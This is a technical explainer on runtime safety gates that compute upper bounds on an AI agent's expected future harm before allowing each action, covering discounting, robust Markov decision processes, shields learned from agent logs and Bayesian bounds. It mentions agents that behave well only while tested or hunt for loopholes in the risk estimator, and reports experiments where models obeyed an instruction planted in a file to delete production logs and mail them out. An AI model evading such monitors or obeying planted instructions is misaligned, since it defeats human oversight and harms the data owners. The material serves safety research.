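# Conservative upper bounds on expected future harm for deciding whether an AI system may act

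## What is an upper bound on expected future harm, and how does a gate use it?

Before an AI system acts, a monitoring program computes an upper bound on expected future harm, a number that should be at least as large as the average harm the action would lead to. A gate compares this number with a threshold. If the number is at or below the threshold, the gate allows the action; if it is above, the gate substitutes something safer. The idea draws on control engineering, statistics and reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn to act from rewards and penalties). Researchers have worked on versions of it for robots, chemical plants and, more recently, software agents that operate phones and computers.

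Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls such tests spot checks. A test that finds bad behaviour proves there is a problem, but a system that passes may still be unsafe, because real use may differ from the test or the system may have recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted. He proposes checking each action before the system takes it, by computing an upper bound on the probability that the action violates a safety specification, and rejecting the action if the bound is too high.

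### States, actions and expected discounted harm

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. The world is in a state s (everything about the present that matters for the future), the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Predicting what an action will lead to requires those probabilities or a world model that stands in for them. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. The designer also adds a harm signal h, which gives the amount of harm at each step as a number, often 1 for a harmful event and 0 otherwise.

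Take an agent that administers a company's servers and, to free some space, proposes to delete the backup of a customer database. The company loses nothing at that step, because the original is still on its disk. But a scheduled job will wipe that disk 500 steps later. The harm signal is 0 all the way to step 500 and 1 there, unless somebody makes a new copy in time. A gate that checked only the next step would let the deletion through. It has to look at expected discounted harm:

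H(s,a) = E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + γ³h₃ + …]

Here the agent takes action a in state s at step 0, h_t is the harm t steps later, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later harm less weight. H also follows a recursion in which it equals the harm now plus γ times the average H of the next situation. Robust value iteration runs the same recursion with the worst plausible model at each step.

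### Who acts afterwards

The formula is incomplete without a continuation policy, the rule for choosing actions after a. The same action in the same state can have a very different H under different continuation policies.

H can be defined using the agent's own policy, so that it forecasts what will happen if the agent carries on as it is. In the server example, H then depends on whether this agent tends to make a fresh copy before a wipe. Because the gate also changes what happens next, the policy that matters is the agent and the gate together. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), robots follow a task policy until the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a limit, and then a separate recovery policy takes over. The paper accordingly estimates risk for the two policies together. If the agent is still learning, a number computed for last week's policy may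 not hold for this week's. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) limits how far each training update may move the policy, partly so that failures observed under the old policy remain informative about the new one.

*agent-risk* (2026) shows how much this matters in practice. It studied gates for AI agents that may try again after a refusal. A log of runs in which every action passed doesn't show what an agent does after being blocked. The study used 7,200 logged episodes to assess two such gates, one that intervened in 14% of episodes and one that intervened in 41%. An analyst who assumed that agents always stop when blocked, and never retry, would have approved one gate that live runs showed to be too harmful.

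A more cautious designer assumes the agent will follow whichever permitted policy leads to the most harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the maximum and minimum probability, over all policies, of reaching a given set of states after a fixed action. Computing the maximum requires no knowledge of the agent's habits or intentions, which is a large advantage if one distrusts the agent. But the maximum is useless if some disastrous action stays available at every later step, because the worst policy includes it and every present action gets the same high number. The bound's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which policies are permitted.

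The designer can also assume that the fallback takes over right after the action. The fallback is whatever happens when the gate refuses, which may be stopping, a known safe policy, or a human decision. H then depends on whether the fallback can still prevent harm after the action. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a risk function of this kind, which evaluates whether a separately trained safety policy could still get the agent out of danger. The assumption is sound only if the gate will still be there at the next step and the fallback is as good as its designer believes. In the database example, once the backup is gone, stopping does not prevent the wipe, so H is as high as under the worst policy. H is close to zero if the fallback is a human operator who notices and copies the database.

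A bound for the worst permitted policy also covers the agent's policy and the fallback, if both are permitted. A bound for the fallback does not cover the agent's policy, so readers of a claimed guarantee should check whether it is for the worst permitted policy, the agent's policy or the fallback.

### The bound and the gate

Nobody knows H exactly, because it depends on how the world actually works. A harm bound U(s,a) is a number computed from data and assumptions so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least as large as H(s,a). We call 1 − δ the confidence, say 95%. The gate allows a in s if U(s,a) is at or below the threshold, and otherwise uses the fallback.

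Real systems differ mostly in what they do when they refuse an action. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone, executes an action if its risk score is at or below a calibrated threshold and abstains otherwise. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer for language-model agents that can check a proposed tool call, try it in a sandbox, or ask a person to approve it. Some designs have no true refusal. Bharadhwaj and colleagues redraw the action up to 100 times and, if every candidate is over the limit, take the one with the lowest estimate. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise falls back on the action with the least predicted risk. A robot in motion may have no better option, but the threshold then no longer limits the risk of the action it takes.

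The threshold limits the harm expected from an action if the bound is right, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. For example, the approval rule in *agent-risk* requires a one-sided 95% bound that puts harm at no more than 0.25. An approved gate may therefore do harm at a rate of up to 0.25, and there is also a 5% chance that the procedure understates the rate. For a single proposal, fixed in advance, and a harm that happens at most once, a gate with a threshold of 0.01 and δ of 0.05 limits the overall chance of letting harm through to 0.06, ignoring discounting. All of δ is added to the threshold because nothing limits the harm when the bound fails. With δ at 0.05, a stricter threshold could lower that 0.06 by at most 0.01.

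Zhang and colleagues define the expected harm of one step as the probability that the action is wrong times the consequence if it is. To bound the average harm of all the actions that a rule would run without checks, they take the average harm in n past records and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 records and an average harm of 0.01, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.039, so the bound is 0.049. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the bound only to 0.069, but reducing the 95% margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 records. The formula also requires independent records drawn from the same distribution as the new cases, and it bounds the average harm over a class of actions, not the harm of a particular action.

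A gate adds a margin to the estimate because even a good estimate can be right on average and still be too low for the action in question. If 100 actions each have an estimated harm of 1%, but half really carry 0% and half 2%, the estimates are perfectly calibrated, yet a gate with a threshold of 1% passes fifty actions at twice the permitted level. Zhang and colleagues say of their own risk scores that calibration does not bound the true harm at each step. Selection makes the problem worse, because a gate passes actions with low scores, and actions whose harm the model underestimates are overrepresented among them. An agent that searches many plans for one that will pass is in effect also searching for plans whose harm the model underestimates.

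In reinforcement learning, upper confidence bounds often serve the opposite purpose, which is to encourage a program to try uncertain actions. The program adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated *reward* and takes the action with the highest total, so it favors actions it has little data on. A gate adds the margin to estimated *harm*, which makes it more likely to block those actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show a related reversal. They start from a training method that deliberately underestimates reward and flip the sign of one term to obtain a learned function that overestimates the probability of failure. A gate's errors are also harder to correct. A program that overestimates an action's reward will try the action and can then improve its estimate, but a gate that overestimates harm blocks the action and never observes the outcome.

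### What discounting leaves out

Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. For a harm that can occur only once, it also makes H a probability, which matters for a gate. Let T be the step at which the harm occurs, with T infinite if it never does. The sum in H then has at most one nonzero term, and H is the average of γ to the power T. Suppose the process also ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. It is still running at step t with probability γ to the power t, so H is exactly the probability that the harm occurs before the process ends. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) derives this for the event of reaching a target set, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise interprets γ as the probability that an episode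 continues.

With γ at 0.99, a common value, the imagined process lasts about 100 steps on average. The wipe of the database at step 500 is certain, but discounting multiplies its harm by 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.007. A gate with a threshold of 0.01 therefore allows the deletion, even with a perfect model of the world and no uncertainty. It also allows any other one-off harm 459 or more steps away. At step 42 the wipe is 458 steps away, H exceeds 0.01, and the fallback takes over. If the fallback can still make a copy, no damage is done. If the early action can't be undone, the refusal comes too late, so discounting is most dangerous for irreversible commitments whose harm comes after a long delay.

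One remedy is a γ much closer to 1. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, calculate that an engineering plant that makes one decision an hour and should have a 70% chance of lasting 20 years (175,200 steps) needs a γ of about 0.999998. When γ equals 1, the H of a one-off harm is the probability that it ever happens. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) define risk this way in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contains a proof that, for reaching a given state, the discounted quantity approaches the undiscounted one as γ goes to 1. When γ is below 1, the discounted value can only be smaller, so a valid bound on discounted harm may be well below the true probability of harm.

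The other remedy is to drop discounting and fix a horizon. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps. The computation is again recursive. The probability is 1 in a failure state, 0 in any other state when no steps remain, and otherwise the average, over possible next states, of the probability of failing within k − 1 steps. Harm within k steps counts in full and later harm is ignored, so the designer has to know roughly how long consequences take to appear.

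If each step carries a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39% over 500 steps and more than 99% over 5,000. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) identifies this as a defect of constraints on staying safe throughout, because they become harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. With γ at 0.99, the same process has an H of only 0.09. Both figures are correct, so whoever sets a threshold needs to decide what period the limit covers. Setting a budget for a whole run is one way to make that period explicit.

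### What can count as harm

The designer chooses the harm signal, since the mathematics works with any. The simplest signal is whether a forbidden event occurs. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. They object to treating the explosion as a large negative yield because the operator then no longer knows how probable an explosion is, and because they find this treatment inappropriate where lives are at stake.

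A graded measure of harm accounts for both small and large harms, but a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can have the same average. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything has the same expected harm as a certain loss of one thousandth of it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about agents that act on stored information, uses two limits for this or a similar reason. The agent proceeds only if the expected loss and the probability of a loss above a set size are both low enough.

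Both kinds of signal record what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparison with a default action. It considers a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients recover. The first treatment has a harm of 0 because it never kills anyone who would have lived, while the second has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies this idea to sequences of decisions. In its example with four patients and two rounds of treatment, surgery in both rounds gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than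 medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

Under this definition, even unlimited trial data cannot determine the harm exactly, because no one observes the same patient both treated and untreated. In the example of Richens and colleagues, the recovery rates (50% without treatment, 80% with it) are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, so a bound based only on those rates has to be 0.2 for both treatments. Li and colleagues get a definite figure by assuming how strongly a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are correlated. That assumption cannot be checked against the data, and Li and colleagues advise trying a range of values. The measured harm also depends on the choice of default. If the default is the gate's own fallback, refusing an action is harmless by definition, and the gate cannot account for any damage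 the refusal causes.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

H already averages over aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains however well one knows the system, as in the toss of a fair coin. The gap between H and U comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model of the world is right, as with a coin of unknown bias. More data can reduce it. Past data usually fit several models that disagree about the future, and Bengio proposes searching for one that is both plausible and cautious. If none of the models under consideration is true, even the most cautious of them offers no guarantee. Learned predictors and fast approximations add their own errors, and the cases used to measure those errors may not resemble the ones the agent meets next. Bengio adds that the agent proposing the actions may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, a problem that engineers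 rarely face in ordinary systems.

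## How does uncertainty about one step become a bound on the whole future?

Data about an agent's actions mostly show what happens one step later, but the harm that a gate has to bound may come hundreds of steps later. Even if a world model is nearly right about each step, its small errors can add up to a very large error in the predicted total harm, so the designer has to work out how large that error can be.

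### The simulation lemma

Let P be the true probabilities of the next state and P̂ the model's probabilities. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between P and P̂ is at most ε, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε. Suppose also that the harm signal lies between 0 and 1 and that the model uses the correct harm signal. For a fixed policy, let H be the true expected discounted harm and Ĥ the expected discounted harm under the model.

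Both quantities equal the harm now plus γ times the average from the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the harm now and leaves two terms:

H − Ĥ = γ(P − P̂)Ĥ + γP(H − Ĥ)

Here PX stands for the average of X over next states drawn from P. The term γ(P − P̂)Ĥ is the error from this step. It is at most γε/(1 − γ), because Ĥ always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The term γP(H − Ĥ) is the error from all later steps, discounted once. If D is the largest gap between H and Ĥ in any state, then D is at most γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

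D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this one for rewards, and the proof works unchanged for harm.

If a model is never off by more than one percentage point, ε is 0.01. With γ at 0.99, the error under the lemma could be as large as 99, when the largest possible total is 100. A gate that added this margin to its prediction would have a vacuous bound. With γ at 0.9, the error could be at most 0.9 out of a possible 10, which may be tolerable. A longer future loosens the bound because there are more steps at which an error can enter and more later harm for each error to affect.

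Simple examples come close to the lemma's bound. In one, the world has a 0.01 probability at each step of falling into a state that does harm of 1 at every step from then on, but the model leaves out this transition and so predicts no harm. When γ is 0.99, the true H is about 50 and the bound is about twice that. When γ is 0.9, the true H is 0.83 and the bound is less than a tenth higher. Zhu and colleagues use a similar chain to show that their version for a fixed number of steps has the right size when errors are small. A better bound therefore has to use more information about the errors than their maximum.

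For harm that can happen only once, the relevant quantity is its probability within T steps. If the true world and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy, one can arrange their random draws so that, at each step, both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they have diverged by step T is then at most Tε. Until they diverge, the harm happens in both or in neither, so the model's probability of harm differs from the true probability by at most Tε.

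With ε at 0.01, the error can reach 0.1 over ten steps and 1 over a hundred, which makes the bound useless. In the deleted backup example, the harm occurs after 500 steps, so keeping the error below 0.01 would require each one-step prediction to be accurate to 0.00002.

### Accurate models and wrong decisions

The lemma assumes that every error shifts probability towards the worst outcome. Zhu and colleagues instead begin with an exact identity that expresses the gap between true and predicted value as a sum of one-step errors. The sum includes only errors in states the policy actually visits, and it weights them by the later value that the model predicts. An error in a state the policy never visits adds nothing, and neither does confusion between two next states that are equally harmful.

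They then construct two cases in which a model's prediction error is a poor guide to the quality of its decisions. In the first, restated in terms of harm, action a leads to harm with probability 1/2, and the model predicts this correctly. Action b leads to harm with probability 1/2 + ε/2, but the model puts it at 1/2 − ε/2. The model is off by only ε, but however small ε is, it ranks b as safer than a when b is more dangerous. In the second case, one part of the next state determines the outcome and another part has no effect on it, such as the colour of a status light. The model is always right about the outcome and always wrong about the light. Its total variation distance from the truth is 1, the maximum, but it predicts the value of every policy exactly.

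Whether a world model is accurate enough for a decision depends on how the error in its predicted harm compares with the gap between that prediction and the gate's threshold. An accuracy figure for the whole model therefore can't settle the question. If the threshold is 0.01 and the predicted harm is 0.0001, a rough model is good enough as long as its error cannot exceed 0.005. If the predicted harm is 0.009, the model must be much more accurate.

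Zhu and colleagues turn this into a rule. The agent departs from its reference behaviour only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error relevant to this comparison; otherwise it keeps to the reference and gathers more data. In small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, over 11,520 requests, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. On three tool-use benchmarks, an agent built on the small language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 63% of tasks on its own, 51% when it accepted every revision that the world model favored, and 92% under the rule. However, the benchmarks measured failed tasks rather than damage, and the error bounds used there were calibrated on earlier requests rather than derived from a proven limit on total variation.

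The same paper warns that even unlimited logs of an agent's actions may not show whether a bad outcome came from its decision rule or its world model, because the model can be perfect on every logged action and wrong about actions the agent never tried. A bound that relies on a model learned from logs needs to account for those untried actions.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A designer can keep every model that fits the data and use the worst of them at each step, instead of computing with one model and adding a margin at the end. The result is a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973. The form used today owes much to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published independently in 2005, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024).

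For each state s and action a, let the uncertainty set C(s,a) contain all the distributions over next states that the data have not ruled out. The robust Bellman equation for harm is then

U(s,a) = h(s,a) + γ · max Σ p(s′)U(s′), with the maximum over all p in C(s,a)

Here U(s′) is the largest U(s′,a′) over the permitted actions a′ if the bound must hold for every permitted policy, or the average over that policy's choice of a′ if it is for one known policy. Most of the literature deals with rewards, where the agent picks the best action and an imagined opponent called nature picks the worst model. A bound on harm for every permitted policy instead uses the action and the model that give the most harm.

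The proof that U is an upper bound on H is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, U and H are both 0. Suppose U is at least H everywhere with k − 1 steps left. Then the average of U under the true distribution is at least the average of H. Since C(s,a) contains the true distribution, the maximum average of U over C(s,a) is at least as large as the average under the true distribution. So U is at least H with k steps left too. The proof assumes only that C(s,a) contains the true distribution for every state and action. If there is a 95% probability that all the sets contain their true distributions, the bound holds with at least that probability.

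When there is no last step, robust value iteration repeats the calculation over all states until the numbers settle. Each sweep shrinks the remaining gap to the solution by a factor of γ, which Grand-Clément proves in terms of rewards. If a gate starts from the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), U is a valid upper bound after every sweep, so the calculation can stop at any time. If it starts from 0, stopping early gives a number that is too low. With γ = 0.99 and a starting value of 100, it takes 917 sweeps to guarantee a result within 0.01 of the solution.

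Finding the worst distribution is easy for the common types of set. In an interval model, every next state has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The algorithm gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most harmful state up to its upper limit, then to the second most harmful, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Another common set limits the L1 distance from an estimate, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For this set, the algorithm takes probability equal to half the permitted distance from the least harmful next states and gives it to the most harmful one. According to *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020), this takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary calculation with a single model.

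### Rectangularity and its price

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst model separately for each state and action. This gives the exact worst case only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that any plausible distribution at one state can occur together with any plausible distribution at another, just as a rectangle includes every combination of its horizontal and vertical positions.

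In practice, the unknowns at different steps are often linked. Suppose a maintenance job runs on a server at one of ten times in the night, but nobody knows which. An agent acts once at each of the ten times, and the action it takes during the job has a 10% chance of destroying data. The chance of harm over the night is 10%, whenever the job runs. A rectangular set treats each time as a separate unknown, so it includes the case where the job runs at all ten times, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The bound is still valid, since the larger set includes all ten real possibilities, but it is more than six times too high. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) acknowledges that such sets may include "absurd models" and make policies more conservative than necessary.

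A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but allows links between the actions available in one state. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose probabilities are linked. The agent is guaranteed an expected reward of 55 if the worst-case model can depend on the action it has just taken, and 75 if the same model must apply to both actions.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time on all large problems. Grand-Clément's proof uses a classic puzzle, whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. In the corresponding decision process, the worst model keeps the agent away from a rewarding state for as long as possible, and it reaches the theoretical limit only if such a trip exists. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore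 also solve the puzzle quickly. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest assumption under which a step-by-step recursion works. Designers mostly accept the pessimism of rectangularity because they need the recursion.

### From an agent's log to a finite chain

All of this requires a finite list of states, which an agent built on a language model doesn't have. Its state is the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies so far. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026), an engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory or has permission to write. The list of answers becomes the state, so ten predicates give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call. If it matters which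 path a deletion targets, either the action type or the predicates must record the path. The fallback is a special action, HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the task.

The harm is a one-off event, an irreversible call, and the method bounds the probability that it happens within T steps, with no discounting. The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- Once the predicates and the action are known, the rest of the transcript adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. This is the Markov assumption.
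- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- HALT always works, from every state in which harm has not yet happened.
- The next state depends on the action and not on which agent took it.
- The engineer knows every next state that an action could lead to, though not how probable each one is.

Other groups had already learned uncertainty sets from data. According to Baheri and Wei's comparison, Suilen et al. (2022) keep Bayesian intervals on the transition probabilities and update them as data come in, while Badings et al. (2023) draw a prescribed number of samples and derive intervals with a stated confidence. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the policy that the method computes. Baheri and Wei wanted a guarantee that holds for any agent and needs only the logs that agents already produce.

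The usual confidence bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance, but the sample size in such logs can depend on the outcomes, because an agent chooses each action based on what has happened so far. For example, it might stop using a tool after the first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n₀ for each state-action pair before anyone looks at the log, then use exactly the first n₀ outcomes and discard the rest. If the log has fewer than n₀ outcomes for a pair, they treat every distribution over that pair's possible next states as plausible. Having too little data for a pair, or none at all, then loosens the bound without invalidating it.

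For pairs with enough data, the uncertainty set contains all distributions within an L1 distance β of the observed frequencies, where

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs, and 1 − δ is the confidence that all R sets contain their true distributions. With 1,000 outcomes, three possible next states, 200 pairs and a confidence of 95%, β is 0.142. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so the calculation can move up to 0.071 of probability from one next state to another.

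One step of the recursion, for an action that has never led to harm in 1,000 trials, looks like this:

| Possible next state | Harm value | Observed frequency | Worst plausible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 0.95 | 0.879 |
| Risky but recoverable | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Irreversible harm | 1 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Expected harm | | 0.010 | 0.081 |

The observed frequencies alone would give an expected harm of 0.01. The robust calculation moves 0.071 of probability from the harmless outcome to the worst one, which raises the expected harm to 0.081. Most of that figure reflects ignorance of the true probabilities, and the L1 set is a crude way to express it. An exact binomial upper limit on the probability of the harmful outcome alone, with the same 5% error shared among 200 pairs, would be about 0.008. L1 sets also shrink slowly as data accumulate. Reducing the movable probability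 from 0.071 to 0.01 would take about 50,000 logged outcomes for the pair instead of 1,000.

### A bound for every permitted agent

Baheri and Wei compute a shield, a list of the actions the agent may take in each state, so that disastrous actions don't make the worst-policy bound useless. HALT is always on the list. Robust value iteration then assumes the most harmful permitted action and the worst plausible model at every step. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the resulting bound is at least the true probability of harm for every agent that keeps to the shield. This holds even if the agent uses the whole transcript, acts at random or changes its behaviour over time. An operator can therefore replace one language model with another and keep the same bound, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

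The shield starts by permitting every action. As long as the bound at the starting state is above the threshold, a greedy search keeps forbidding one action in one state at a time, choosing removals that lower the risk a lot and hinder a goal-directed agent little. It also tries to keep the goal reachable. The search always ends with a valid shield, because permitting only HALT gives a bound of zero, but that shield is not guaranteed to be the least restrictive one.

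The designers may build the shield from the same log they use to certify it. If the uncertainty sets contain the truth, the bound holds for all possible shields at once, so choosing a shield after seeing the data does not invalidate it. Zhu and colleagues rely on the same property in their finite worlds, where one audit of 664 queries covered 200 successive requests. Checking each request separately would have taken 350,400 queries.

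Shielding a finite model is an established technique, and Baheri and Wei do not present the guarantee for all agents as new. They describe Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) as the closest work to theirs. The shield in that work allows exactly the policies that are safe in the robust model, which a greedy search cannot guarantee. However, the shield needs a simulator that can supply a set number of samples for every state-action pair. Reed and Lahijanian (2025) also compute a shield, using an interval model built by kernel regression.

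### What the experiments found

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities and could compute the exact risk. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, each move goes astray with probability 0.16, and a task lasts 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst agent almost certainly reaches an unsafe cell. From 12,000 logged episodes and a threshold of 0.10, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.009, and an adversary that played the worst permitted policy caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes.

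The certificate was thus eight times too high, but still much tighter than the simulation lemma's bound. With an error of 0.071 per step, as in the table above, the lemma's Tε over 16 steps is 1.1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The robust recursion does better because moving probability between next states raises the bound only where those states differ in harm, and the shield keeps the agent away from most such places. More data also lowered the certified risk, which for the same shield fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

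A procedure that issues certificates with 95% confidence should succeed on at least 95% of fresh datasets, so Baheri and Wei repeated it on 100 independent datasets of 2,500 episodes each and 100 more of 12,000 each. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the threshold every time. If the certificates failed as often as 5% of the time, a run of 100 successes would be very unlikely, so the method is more cautious than 95% confidence requires. This caution restricts the agent more. The shield on the grid forbade 50.5% of all state-action pairs, but it would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used the outcomes it discarded.

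The other test environment is a simulated file system in which the agent has to make an authorized change to production files. It should read a file to obtain confirmation before it changes permissions and writes. Harm comes from changing production files without confirmation, or from deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The log consisted of 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither, so it contained no example of the dangerous sequences. Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from this log, over 200 random seeds:

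| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies taken as exact (plug-in) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield gave unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified that there was no risk and forbade nothing. An adversary did harm on every seed. The certificate for the logged agent failed in the same way, although it is true of that agent. The robust method assumes that an action never logged in a given state could lead to any of its possible next states, so it blocked the dangerous steps even though the log contained no examples of them going wrong. It forbade only about 4 of the 96 state-action pairs,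 and a competent agent still finished 99% of its tasks.

A certified risk of 0.00 from a finite log presumably means that, on the engineer's list of possible outcomes, no permitted action leads towards harm. The certificate then depends mainly on the list and hardly at all on the statistics. If the engineer overlooks one possible outcome of a permitted action, the guarantee no longer holds, however many episodes the log contains.

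Finally, Baheri and Wei tested the shield on live language models without recomputing it. The seven controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), with each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

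Without the shield, the largest model obeyed the planted instruction in 31 of the 39 attacks. The shield stopped it by blocking only the deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. It tended to change permissions too early, and when the shield refused and prompted the model again, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A fallback that halted at the first refusal would have ended those episodes.

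These are small models in a sandbox with six tools. The theorem covers the worst permitted behaviour, so in principle the agent's strength doesn't matter. In practice, a stronger agent is more likely to find an effect of a tool call that the engineer didn't list, or a fact about the environment that no predicate records.

### Testing the Markov assumption

The choice of predicates is the main source of risk. If the predicates omit something that affects what happens next, the state no longer determines the probabilities, and the sets built from the log may not contain the true distribution for the current situation. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state depends on the previous one when the current state and action are held fixed. On the grid, none of 160 testable pairs showed such a dependence, and in the file system none of 15 did. When Baheri and Wei deliberately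 removed the predicate for confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed, so the test can detect a missing predicate.

Passing the test proves much less, because the test covers only pairs that occur often enough in the log, which leaves out the rare and dangerous ones, and can detect only the kind of dependence it looks for. For example, a fact from ten steps back may matter without leaving any trace in the previous state. Including more of the history soon leaves too little data for each comparison. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action, the number of testable pairs on the grid fell from 160 to none. An engineer who repairs the predicates after a failed test needs a fresh log for the certificate, because the definition of the states now depends on the old log.

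A designer can instead allow the next state to depend somewhat on the hidden history. If the next state's distribution varies with that history by at most η in L1 distance, the certified risk over T steps grows by at most Tη/2, which is the simulation lemma's Tε with ε = η/2. For a ten-step task, η has to be below 0.002 to keep this increase under 0.01. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the certified risk if taken at face value. It may be pure noise, since shuffled data gave differences of up to about 0.20. We therefore can't determine from the log whether a violation is harmless or large enough to make the certificate useless.

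## How can a Bayesian reasoner bound harm without knowing which theory is true?

A Bayesian reasoner does not need the Markov assumption, because each of its theories can use the whole history to predict the next observation. The reasoner starts with a list of theories and assigns each one a prior, its probability before any data come in. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The updated probability is the theory's posterior. If the true theory is on the list, the reasoner can bound the harm of an action by computing the harm under every theory that is still plausible.

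Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove several bounds of this kind. They consider a set of theories that are all equally compatible with the data, where one is correct but nobody knows which. Following the majority can go wrong because the correct theory may be in the minority. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is always safe to use, since it can't be lower than the correct theory's. In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, and a set large enough to contain the correct theory will usually also contain one that predicts disaster, so the hard part is deciding which theories to ignore.

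Suppose four theories remain, and each gives a probability that a proposed action leads to harm:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to the average harm probability, 0.054. If D is true, the average is about 17 times too low.

The harm probability can cover the whole future, as long as each calculation uses a single theory from start to finish. This avoids the higher bound that rectangularity produces. For the nightly maintenance job, there would be ten theories, one for each possible time. Under each theory, the chance of harm is 10%, so the bound is 10% instead of 65%.

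### Independent data

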